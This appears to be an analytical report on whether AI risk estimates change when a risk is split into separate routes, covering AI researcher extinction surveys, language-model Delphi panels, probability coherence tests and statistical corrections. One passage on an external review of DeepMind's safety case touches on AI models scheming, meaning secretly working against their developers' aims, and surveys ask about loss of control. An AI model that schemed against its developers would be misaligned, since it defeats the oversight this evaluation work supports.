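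A computer simulation then combined the estimates. In each round it selected one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculated the damage. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the problem with Carlsmith's superforecasters, whose medians for the separate premises did not multiply to their median for the whole. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the numbers but not any uncertainty about whether the team had chosen the right steps, so it is probably too narrow.

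### From nine scenarios to a limit on risk

Murray and his co-authors advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet. They hope developers and regulators will eventually be able to compare such estimates with a limit, as in aviation. US aviation guidance requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

A limit on all damage from AI-assisted cyber-attacks could not apply directly to nine scenarios. The methodology paper therefore includes a step in which someone judges how the modelled scenarios relate to the broader category and adjusts the limit to match. Suppose the overall limit is $10 billion a year and experts believe the nine scenarios account for half of the damage. The limit for those nine is then $5 billion, and an estimate of $4 billion is within it. If the nine really account for only a quarter of the damage,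 their limit should be $2.5 billion, and the same estimate exceeds it.

People in the fault-tree experiments made much the same judgment, and they assigned too little probability to the missing causes. If cybersecurity experts did the same, they would overestimate the share of damage that the nine scenarios cover and set the limit for those scenarios too high.

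## Do estimates of AI risk hold steady when the risk is redescribed?

No published experiment appears to have given reviewers of an AI safety case or risk register packed and unpacked descriptions of the same AI risk, so the evidence on whether their estimates would hold steady is indirect. It comes from surveys that worded a question in several ways and from tests of language models, which researchers have begun to use in place of expert panels.

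The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could define a cyber risk as unacceptable if the chance of losing a certain sum of money or number of lives exceeds a set threshold. Researchers could show reviewers the same evidence about one AI system and ask a random half for the probability of such a loss. The other half would give separate probabilities for a loss through ransomware, stolen data, damaged infrastructure or any other route. If the second half's average total exceeded the first half's average estimate by more than overlap between the routes could explain, splitting the risk would have raised the estimate.

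Reviewers don't always get as far as giving a probability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, meaning to work secretly against their developers' aims. DeepMind did not analyse how much confidence each claim needed, and the reviewers did not pursue this because objections to the argument were still unresolved. They recommend that reviewers judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of the case before reading the developer's assessment. This would keep the developer's verdict from influencing them, but its list of claims still could, because they have to read those claims to review the case.

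### Three questions about extinction

The best evidence from AI experts is now three years old. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each researcher received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

In the broad version of the question, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A narrower version specified the cause as people's inability to control advanced AI systems. The third version was the same as the broad one but with a limit of 100 years.

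Everyone also divided a total of 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table includes some figures from the later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Event | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
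|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad outcome, as one of five that total 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

AI advances could cause extinction without anyone losing control of AI, for example if someone used a system under their control to design a weapon. Extinction from loss of control therefore cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high, at 10% compared with 5%. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, from much smaller groups.

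The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference in answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for the broad question and 51% for the narrow one, so a four-point shift doubled the median. The means differ by 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published spread of answers, is about 1 to 5.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

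Nobody estimated the other routes to extinction, such as misuse or accidents, so this was not a full test of splitting. But the average estimate for this one route was already higher than the average for extinction overall, so adding estimates for the other routes could only have widened the gap.

A natural explanation, from support theory, is that "inability to control" suggests a particular story, while "future AI advances" leaves the reader to think of one. The basic noise model cannot explain the result, because random misreading of memories pulls all estimates towards 50% without changing their order.

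The narrower question can also be read as asking how likely extinction would be if people had already lost control. Some researchers may have read it that way, and a higher answer would then be consistent. The time limit, which nobody could misread in this way, lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, as it should have.

Grace and her co-authors describe the answers as mostly consistent. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to learn whether AI researchers take extinction seriously, because the median was at least 5% in every version. Someone with a safety limit of 7% would find the answers less reassuring, since the median is below that limit under one wording and above it under the other.

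In the question with the fixed total, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the broad extinction question. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, because "extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and perhaps other disasters. The medians were equal, so the difference came mainly from people who gave high answers.

This may be because the probabilities had to add up to 100%. A researcher asked only about extinction can answer 40% without saying how likely the good outcomes are, which the question with five outcomes requires. The Dutch and Stanford doctors differed in much the same way. However, the two survey questions also described different events, and one assumed that machines would surpass people at every task, so the format may not be the whole cause.

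### All tasks and all occupations

A larger inconsistency appeared when the survey team asked about dates. Some researchers predicted when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, while others predicted when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should arrive no later than the first.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance for all tasks | Year with a 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
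|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Splitting may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Full automation requires every job to be automatable, so one job that is hard to automate is enough to delay it. After the earlier questions, everyone had such a job in mind. People asked about "every task" may never have thought of such a case.

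But the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have thought that automating an occupation meant employers would actually replace the workers, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Asking some people about all occupations without the preamble would show how much of the gap comes from the list of jobs.

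One part of the survey did isolate the effect of a longer list. The researchers read a definition of AI safety research with examples, then said how much society should prioritise it. Half of them saw an additional example, about reducing bias in AI models. The extra example made no detectable difference among 1,329 people, with an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. This is the closest the survey came to an unpacking experiment, but it measured a priority instead of a probability, and both groups saw several other examples.

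The survey also had a residual category. Respondents rated how much concern 11 AI scenarios deserved, from false information to a powerful system with the wrong goals, and could add one of their own under "other". Only 115 of 1,345 did, and three-quarters of them thought their addition deserved substantial or extreme concern. The low response resembles the neglect of "all other problems" in the fault-tree studies, but many people may have skipped the box because filling it in took effort.

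The survey's leader wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* that her team had run another edition in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon". An edition with the same questions would show whether the 5% and 10% medians changed during a period of rapid AI progress.

### Wording effects that have nothing to do with splitting

An estimate can also change when nobody divides the event. The survey team asked about timing in two ways. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Both questions described the same event in the same detail. So if a more detailed risk estimate differs from a less detailed one, that doesn't prove that splitting caused the difference.

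Far larger effects are possible. Grace and her co-authors cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. A difference of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. AI Impacts explains that the people who gave the low estimates had first seen the odds of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". These events were not ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the study changed the scale people used rather than splitting the risk into sub-scenarios.

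AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers' 5% stands for a tiny probability. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1. Researchers who had thought a good deal about advanced AI also gave similar or slightly higher figures than the rest, although they had presumably had more occasion to compare its risks with other rare dangers. Even if the effect is real, the experiment does not show which format produces better estimates. These points are fair and defend the 5% against the charge that it stands for a tiny probability, but they don't show that the figure is independent of the question's wording.

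Comparisons between surveys are even harder to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5% and the median fell between 40% and 60%. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, more than two years after the original survey. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and replaced free answers with ranges. With so many differences, it is impossible to tell how much of the tenfold gap in medians came from the wording.

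The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that brought together subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. Grace and colleagues report that the forecasters' median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among experts on existential risk in general. Estimates can thus differ much more between forecasters than they did between wordings in the 2023 survey.

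In a forecasting tournament that covers several causes of extinction, a valid test of additivity would add up each forecaster's probabilities for the causes, allow for any causes missing from the list, and compare the sum with that forecaster's probability of extinction overall. Comparing the sum of the median forecasts for the causes with the median forecast for extinction overall would be weak evidence either way, because medians need not add up even when every forecaster is consistent.

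The institute's later work on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows how restating an estimate can change its meaning after experts have given it. Panel members predicted what share of their fellow members would say, in 2030, that AI most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first published this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and later corrected it, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. The two can differ widely, because an expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that most of the panel would choose it.

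The description of the scenario had changed too. In the corrected version, the real state of AI has to match only some of the listed achievements. Anyone who thinks they must all come true is judging a much less likely event. The change was a correction, not an experiment, since everyone on the panel had answered the same question.

### Language models in place of an expert panel

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers now simulate them. SaferAI simulated panels for eight of the nine kinds of cyber-attack it studied, but did not vary the attack steps.

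*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, to language models. In a human Delphi study, experts independently give estimates and reasons. An organiser then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, often over several months. Lorenz and Fritz give the same language model several expert roles, usually five, and have another copy of the model write the summaries.

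Nobody can observe the true probability that a hypothetical attack succeeds, so Lorenz and Fritz began with the success rates of AI agents on three published tests of hacking skill, which they could check. They hid one result at a time and had the panel estimate it from the others. The two strongest commercial models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the average of the other agents would have missed by 12 to 20 points. The correlations between the estimated and true rates were between 0.91 and 0.98.

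The panels also responded to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlation on one test fell from 0.97 to −0.22, which confirms that the models were using information about the agents. The panellists were worse at estimating their own uncertainty, and the ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

For questions without a known answer, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human experts. They repeated two studies of cyber risk, including SaferAI's human panel on ransomware, and a well-known study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on distant dates and open-ended numbers, where the human experts were also least certain.

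One disagreement with the ransomware panel came from the wording of the question. The models' written reasons showed that it was unclear what they were supposed to assume. The estimates became consistent after Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran the panel again. Hill's search planners may have faced a similar ambiguity when they judged each exit from the woods, but they could not be questioned again as easily as the models.

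Lorenz and Fritz list several things that a user can change between runs: the evidence, the wording, the model, the expert roles, and whether the panel remembers its earlier answers. None of these concerns how an analyst divides a risk, and the quantities to estimate come from an existing risk model. They say a reliable estimator must be accurate on questions with known answers and sensitive to relevant evidence. An equally basic condition would be that the total stays the same when the analyst divides the risk differently.

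Accuracy on single quantities does not guarantee that estimates hold steady when a risk is redescribed. Suppose an attack has five successive steps, each with a true probability of 80%, so the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time. A panel that overestimates every step by 5 points would put the whole attack at 44%, and one that underestimates every step by 5 points would put it at 24%. Five-point errors are typical of the good results on the hacking tests. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but the habits that produce unpacking effects push many estimates in the same direction.

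### Do language models give coherent probabilities?

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested directly whether language models follow the rules of probability. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, all long out of date. They wrote 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics and society, and asked the models for the probabilities of each event and of various combinations.

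One of their tests amounts to splitting a category into two parts. "A" and "B but not A" do not overlap, and together they make up "A or B", so a coherent set of answers satisfies

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

People's average result is above zero because they assign too much probability to the parts. Zhu and Griffiths found the same pattern in all four models. In each family, the larger model's result was closer to zero, though no model was fully coherent.

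Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian sampler, a model in which people estimate probabilities from small samples and adjust them away from the extremes. But they recognise that a much cruder process, a program that answered 50% to every question, would have a similar effect, with its combined estimates exceeding zero by 50 points. Human-like errors are therefore not enough to show that a language model arrives at its estimates the way people do.

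Newer models do better. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study of joint events by Imannezhad and colleagues that found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's.

Jhang's own research tests whether a language model becomes more reliable if it gives several estimates instead of one. The main experiments covered six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol received a description of Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a list of every bird he has seen, and gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five weighted estimates of the same probability, it gave figures from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

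The two answers agree almost perfectly, but this doesn't show that either is coherent. Checking that would require the model's answer to "Tomasz drives a long-haul truck", which should be at least as high. Jhang's design includes such comparisons. The models judge each of two statements, "both", and "at least one", either in four unconnected requests or together in one. Only the unconnected requests resemble the position of a reviewer who never sees the other description, because a joint request reveals that the answers have to fit together.

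More estimates did not reliably help. In a later experiment that Jhang preregistered, asking the model for weights along with its estimates raised the average error on problems with a calculable answer by 2.75 points. It also widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of a question by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed each result by less than 0.07 points. So the request itself changed the model's answers and made them depend more on the framing.

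Another of Jhang's experiments used three options that covered every possibility. When a model estimated the probabilities of all three in one answer and Jhang then scaled them to total 100%, one measure of error improved, but a gain in accuracy was not confirmed. Scaling corrects the total but doesn't show which of the three probabilities was wrong.

Many risk registers describe likelihood in words instead of numbers, so estimates can also depend on how a language model converts those words into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models convert 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models largely matched an average from 20 studies of people, but put "possible" at about 51, compared with 37 for people. A register entry marked "possible" could therefore be rated about 14 points higher if a language model converts it instead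 of a person.

Petridis and his co-authors also added up the numbers for opposite words.

| Pair of words | Total for language models | Total for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| Improbable and probable | 91.3 | 84 |
| Unlikely and likely | 95.7 | 85 |

They compare these shortfalls with the unpacking effect, although they note that the mechanism is different. The direction is different too, since separately judged parts usually total more than 100% in the unpacking effect. The shortfalls also break no rule of probability, because "likely" and "unlikely" are vague words whose typical meanings don't have to add up to 100%. The results are better evidence about translation between words and numbers than about whether a model's estimate of a risk would change if the risk were redescribed.

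### Why a repeatable estimate can still depend on the description

A language model can answer the same question a thousand times, which makes its estimates look dependable. What repetition removes is random variation. The average of many answers to one question approaches

true probability + shift caused by the description,

and the second term stays the same however often anyone repeats the question.

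Suppose a model's estimates of the probability of a harm average 2%, but its estimates for four non-overlapping routes to that harm total 4% on average. Single runs of either version typically stray by about one percentage point, so after 100 runs of each, both averages are known to within about 0.2 points. They are still two points apart, and more runs would only make that difference more certain. A developer who used only one version would see a narrow range and no sign of the discrepancy.

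The surveys of AI researchers also produced contradictory results that recurred from one survey to the next. The median estimates were 5% for extinction from AI advances and 10% for extinction from loss of control in both 2022 and 2023. The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations appeared in three surveys over seven years.

Asking the same question each time can still reveal a trend, because any constant effect of the wording cancels out when someone compares answers over time. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Researchers had clearly come to expect faster progress, but how much faster depends on the description.

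Agreement between experts, like repetition, can't show whether a shared list of claims has shifted their estimates. Barrett and his co-authors propose a visual summary of a safety case that includes "scientific agreement", based on whether outsiders such as regulators have reviewed the case thoroughly. Those reviewers would all work from the same list of claims. Carlsmith's reviewers shared six premises, and SaferAI's nine experts shared one set of attack steps. If a simulated panel's estimates match a human panel's on the same list, the list may have shifted both in the same way.

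Asking for reasons doesn't remove the problem either. When Petridis and his co-authors had models explain their numbers, each model's answers became more consistent from one run to the next, but differed more from the other models' answers. Someone who tested only one model would have seen only the gain in consistency.

Simulated panels could at least make the missing comparison easier to run. A researcher could ask one panel to estimate the whole risk and another, with no shared memory, to estimate each route to it, then repeat this for hundreds of risks and several ways of dividing each. The results would show whether language models' estimates hold steady when a risk is divided. Researchers would still need to test human reviewers separately, because people reach their estimates differently and, on the evidence so far, contradict themselves more often.

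## Which description should be trusted, and what narrows the gap?

A reviewer may be right to raise an estimate from 2% to 4% after reading a list of routes to a harm if the list names a route the reviewer had forgotten. If the reviewer had already considered every route, the increase is probably an error.

Reviewers can check which of these happened by writing down every route they can think of before they see the list. A rise in their estimate from a route they hadn't written down deserves more trust than one from routes they had already considered.

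### Estimates scored against correct answers

Few unpacking experiments can show which description gave the better estimate, because in most of them the correct probability is unknown. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, avoided this problem by using an imaginary case whose correct probabilities could be calculated. They gave 50 British intelligence analysts facts about a detained man who belonged to one of four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. The analysts knew how common each tribe was and how often its members had each of 12 features, such as speaking a particular language. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

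Half of the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an official technique in which an analyst rates every piece of evidence against every hypothesis. Their estimates for the four tribes added up to 177% on average, compared with 154% for the other analysts. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the technique helped. When the same analysts judged whether the man was friendly or hostile, the two estimates added up to 95% in the group using the technique and 98% in the other group.

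The packed questions therefore gave a much better total. The analysts had a complete list of tribes and all the relevant facts in front of them, so they had nothing to be reminded of and the extra 54 to 77 points were error. But a total near 100% doesn't make the packed answers accurate. Answers of 90% for "friendly" and 10% for "hostile" would also total 100%, but the correct figures are 46% and 54%. Mandel and his co-authors scored only the four separate estimates, which missed by 23 points on average, compared with 33 for random numbers.

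In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, people overlooked real causes that the diagram left out, so they could learn from a fuller list. A packed estimate is safer when the reviewer already knows all the routes, but unpacking is more useful if they probably don't.

### When dividing a question improves the answer

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports better results from another kind of division. To estimate the probability of A, a person chooses a related event B and considers A both with and without it:

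P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B).

Suppose a system's safeguards have a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding with the flaw and a 5% chance without it. The overall chance of success is (20% × 50%) + (80% × 5%), or 14%. In two experiments with graduate business students and 32 general knowledge questions, estimates built this way were more accurate than direct ones. They also changed less when the students answered the questions again.

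This result doesn't justify adding up the estimates for a list of routes. The formula averages the two conditional estimates, so if both are 5 points too high, the answer is also 5 points too high. Adding accumulates the errors, so estimates for four separate routes that are each 5 points too high give a total that is 20 points too high.

Even the averaging formula can increase random error. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the error in a combined estimate, based on the properties of its parts. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 10 points, independently of the others, and B has a 50% chance. If A has a 70% chance with B and 30% without it, the combined estimate is typically off by about 8 points, so dividing the question helps. If the chances are 90% and 10%, it is off by about 11 points, because a mistake about B matters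 more.

Few researchers have compared forecasts built from parts with a control group's direct forecasts of the same events. Results from general knowledge questions are weak evidence that an estimate of a new risk can be trusted when it is built from parts.

### Fixed totals and defined remainders

Witteman and colleagues advise people to estimate all the entries on a list together and make them total exactly 100%. This prevents totals above 100%, but the list can still affect the answers, as it did for the Stanford doctors.

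Requiring the entries to sum to 100% can itself inflate the estimate for a rare harm. For example, a reviewer who believes a harm has a 2% chance and is pulled only weakly towards equal shares (λ = 0.05) would give it 4.4% on a form with two entries, "harm" and "no harm". On a form that lists four routes to the harm and "no harm", the same reviewer's probabilities for the routes would total 5.9%.

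An analyst can avoid this second increase by first asking the reviewer for the total probability of the harm, then asking them to assume the harm has happened and divide 100% among the routes. The number of routes then can't change the total. But remembering a forgotten route at that stage can't change it either, so the reviewer should read the list of routes before giving the total.

Scaling the answers to total 100% afterwards is a weaker substitute. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports a test of two AI models, Jev and Qwen3.8-27B, on items with three possible labels. When the models judged each label separately, Jev's probabilities totalled 114% on average and Qwen's 71%. After both were scaled to 100%, they still disagreed with the probabilities the same models gave when choosing among all three labels at once. The disagreement was 0.096 for Jev and 0.085 for Qwen, so the two formats differed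 in more than their totals.

Witteman and her co-authors also recommend replacing vague options such as "other" with well-defined events. No risk register can name everything, but its author can define the remainder by a rule, such as "any incident that investigators would not file under the causes above", and then use past records to estimate its share. If 3 of the last 20 incidents had causes missing from the register at the time, 15% of the total is a reasonable starting point. The developer of a new kind of AI system may have no such records.

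Asking for frequencies may also narrow the gap, because *Support Theory* reports less subadditivity for frequency judgments than for probability judgments. A reviewer could estimate how many of 1,000 similar systems would cause the harm within a year, though similar systems are harder to imagine when the system is the first of its kind.

### Comparing possibilities at the same level of detail

People judge a possibility as more likely when it is described specifically and its alternatives are left vague. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore encourage doctors to break up broad categories and compare diagnoses that are about equally specific. They suggest that spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis could also reduce overconfidence in it.

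The intelligence analysts' results show that this advice has limits. The analysts judged four equally specific tribes in a row on the same page, but their probabilities still added up to far more than 100%. Doctors or reviewers who follow the advice probably also need to make their probabilities add up to a fixed total.

People can also judge how many times more likely one possibility is than another. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites recent work in which these ratio judgments had an advantage over direct estimates. But a ratio alone doesn't determine the size of a risk. Theft is twice as likely as an accident whether the probabilities are 2% and 1% or 20% and 10%.

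An analyst also cannot solve the problem by finding the one correct list of possibilities. *How Many Alternatives?* argues that in many practical predictions and diagnoses, people can reasonably disagree about how to divide the possibilities, or cannot name them all in advance.

### Asking with more than one list

Showing people that a list is arbitrary doesn't seem to stop it from affecting their answers. In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, participants gave households with incomes of $75,000 or less 49% of a university's aid when those households formed one bracket, and 95% when they were split into five. In a second experiment, 98 people saw both sets of brackets and were assigned one by student number, yet the brackets still clearly affected their answers. The result may not carry over fully to probabilities, because people dividing money may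 have wanted to give every bracket something. But it suggests that reviewers should answer with both lists instead of just looking at both.

The simplest way to combine two answers is to average them. Averaging works if the two lists bias the estimate in opposite directions by about the same amount, which an analyst usually can't know. The decision analysts who judged the future size of their society gave medians of 12% and 27%, depending on the list. The average is 19.5%, which is too high if both lists raised the estimate, as the equal-shares model implies they did.

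An analyst can instead use the model to infer the underlying belief. The answers were 15 points apart, and equal shares (20% and 80%) would have been 60 points apart, so λ is 15/60, or 0.25. Removing the pull toward equal shares from the first answer leaves (12% − 0.25 × 20%)/0.75, or 9.3%. This calculation assumes that the pull was equally strong for both lists and that neither list brought new possibilities to mind.

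### Interior additivity

Subtraction can remove the pull towards equal shares without a second list. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu propose a correction based on the differences between judged probabilities. In a simple version with separate yes-or-no questions, an equal share is always one half, and the equal-shares formula becomes

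P(E) = (1 − λ) × q(E) + λ/2.

Here q(E) is again the underlying belief. If A and B are neighbouring ranges, subtracting one answer from another removes the λ/2:

P(A or B) − P(A) = (1 − λ) × q(B).

Adding B to any other range should therefore raise the answer by the same amount. Clemen and Ulu call this property interior additivity. The table applies this to share-index ranges from an example in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025), with invented percentages and λ set to 0.2.

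| Index at the end of the year | Underlying belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,500 | 40% | 42% |
| 6,500 to 7,000 | 20% | 26% |
| Below 7,000 | 60% | 58% |

Asking directly about the middle range gives 26%, which is too high. Subtracting the other part's 42% from the whole's 58% gives 16%, which is too low because it is the belief multiplied by 1 − λ. The answers are enough to calculate λ. The two parts total 68%, 10 points more than the whole, and in this model the excess is λ/2, so λ is 0.2. Dividing 16% by 0.8 then recovers the belief of 20%.

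Clemen and Ulu call their evidence for the method preliminary. The method suits quantities on a scale, such as financial damage, because a reviewer can judge the chances of losing more than $1 million and more than $10 million, and the analyst can subtract the second from the first. It suits rare harms poorly, because if each answer has a random error of 3 percentage points, the difference between two answers has an error of about 4 points, which is larger than many of the risks in question.

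### Estimating and removing the bias

In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava and colleagues fitted their model to two data sets to estimate how far answers were pulled toward equal shares and toward earlier answers. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and on whether they appeared on one page or separate pages. Some bias remained even with careful design, so they correct the answers afterwards.

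To illustrate the correction, suppose an expert believes an event has a 5% chance, an equal share would be 25%, and the expert's only previous answer was 20%. If the weights on these three numbers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expert writes 10.5%. An analyst who knows the weights can subtract 5 points for the equal share and 2 points for the previous answer, then divide by 0.7 to recover the 5%. An analyst who wrongly uses weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 will get 7.5%. Nobody can work out the weights from a single answer, so the correction needs many answers to comparable questions, which a review of one safety case may not supply.

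### Experts who use different lists

If experts draw up their own lists, no single list can push all their estimates in the same direction, but the estimates are then difficult to combine. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* addresses this problem. An analyst could add up each expert's probabilities within the same broad categories. But an expert who divided a category into five will tend to give it a higher total probability than an expert who left it whole, so the average will partly depend on how finely each expert divided it.

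An expert whose list lacks an entry has in effect skipped a question. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* addresses groups in which some people skip questions and others contradict themselves, two problems that ordinary averaging cannot handle. One solution is to find the single coherent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared differences from everyone's answers.

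Suppose one expert gives 3% to theft and 2% to misuse, the only two routes to a harm, while another gives 3% to the harm as a whole. The closest coherent estimates are about 2.3% for theft, 1.3% for misuse and 3.7% for the harm.

### Adjusting one person's answers

The same calculation can reconcile one person's answers. If a reviewer gives a harm a 2% chance as a whole and a 1% chance by each of four routes, the closest coherent answers are 0.6% for each route and 2.4% for the harm.

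*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof that this adjustment improves accuracy when the rules involve only addition and subtraction. The guarantee applies to the squared error of all the answers taken together. If the harm's true chance is 2%, with 0.5% for each route, the adjustment improves the four small estimates but makes the overall estimate worse. The guarantee therefore doesn't help with a decision that depends on whether the overall risk is below a limit.

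The adjusted answer also depends on how many routes the risk is divided into. If the reviewer had given 2% to each of two routes, the parts would still have totalled 4%, but the adjusted figure for the harm would be 2.7%. With more routes, the calculation spreads the correction over more numbers, so the original estimate of the whole changes less. An analyst who wants to treat the two descriptions equally would have to choose weights that do so.

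Mandel and his co-authors applied an adjustment of this kind to the intelligence analysts' estimates for the four tribes. For example, an analyst who gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% would lose 5 points from each. The adjustment cut the average error by 35%, from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts cut it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Averaging just three analysts' estimates gave most of the benefit of averaging. A simpler adjustment, dividing each analyst's answers by their total, worked slightly better than the first, with an average error of 13 points rather than 15.

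Those reductions are less impressive when compared with ignoring the evidence and giving every tribe 25%. That would produce an error of 13.5 points, which is smaller than the average analyst's error even after the adjustment. Mandel and his co-authors also found that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. However, averaging improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the answers came from analysts, so it did bring out some of the analysts' knowledge.

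An analyst can also give more weight to people who contradict themselves less. Collins and colleagues reanalysed data from *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, in which 58 students judged sets of related statements, such as whether the first man on the moon was Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin, or one of the two. Weighting by coherence reduced the error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. It worked better when dozens of other questions separated the related statements, because people who are guessing tend to forget their earlier answers, while people who know the answer stay consistent without trying.

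Weighting by coherence also improved accuracy in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, which used nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. With the intelligence analysts, it did slightly worse than equal weighting. A reviewer who writes 0% beside every route to a harm is perfectly coherent and would therefore receive full weight.

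### A stability test for reviewers

There is no evidence that any of these remedies works for reviewers of AI systems, and the size of the gap they would need to close is unknown. A developer or regulator could measure the gap by randomly assigning some reviewers to judge a harm as a whole and others to judge each route to it separately.

Every reviewer would read the same safety case and test results. The harm would have a precise definition and a one-year limit, and the list would contain four or five routes plus a defined category for everything else. Reviewers would assign each incident to its main cause so that the routes do not overlap. Both groups would answer on the same scale, since changing the scale can itself change estimates. The route-by-route answers should not have to add up to a fixed total, because that would hide part of the effect.

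The main result would be the ratio of the summed parts to the whole. The researchers should add up each reviewer's answers and then average across reviewers, instead of adding up medians. A ratio of 1 would mean the description made no difference on average. Mandel and colleagues report a ratio of 2.4 from earlier experiments, in which undergraduates judged the chance of terrorism as a whole, or separately the chances of terrorism by al-Qaeda and by others.

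Two more groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would read the list of routes but give a single number, which would separate the effect of seeing the routes from the effect of estimating each one. The other would write its own list. *Divide and conquer?* describes an experiment with a similar design, in which some people estimated quantities using components the experimenter had chosen and others used components they chose themselves.

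The number of reviewers needed to detect an effect depends on its size compared with the spread of their answers. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires roughly 15.7/d² reviewers per group, where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Ding and Feldman found a d of 0.40 for the job-offer question, which would require about 100 reviewers per group. The general practitioners' first case had a d of about 1.6, which would require fewer than ten per group.

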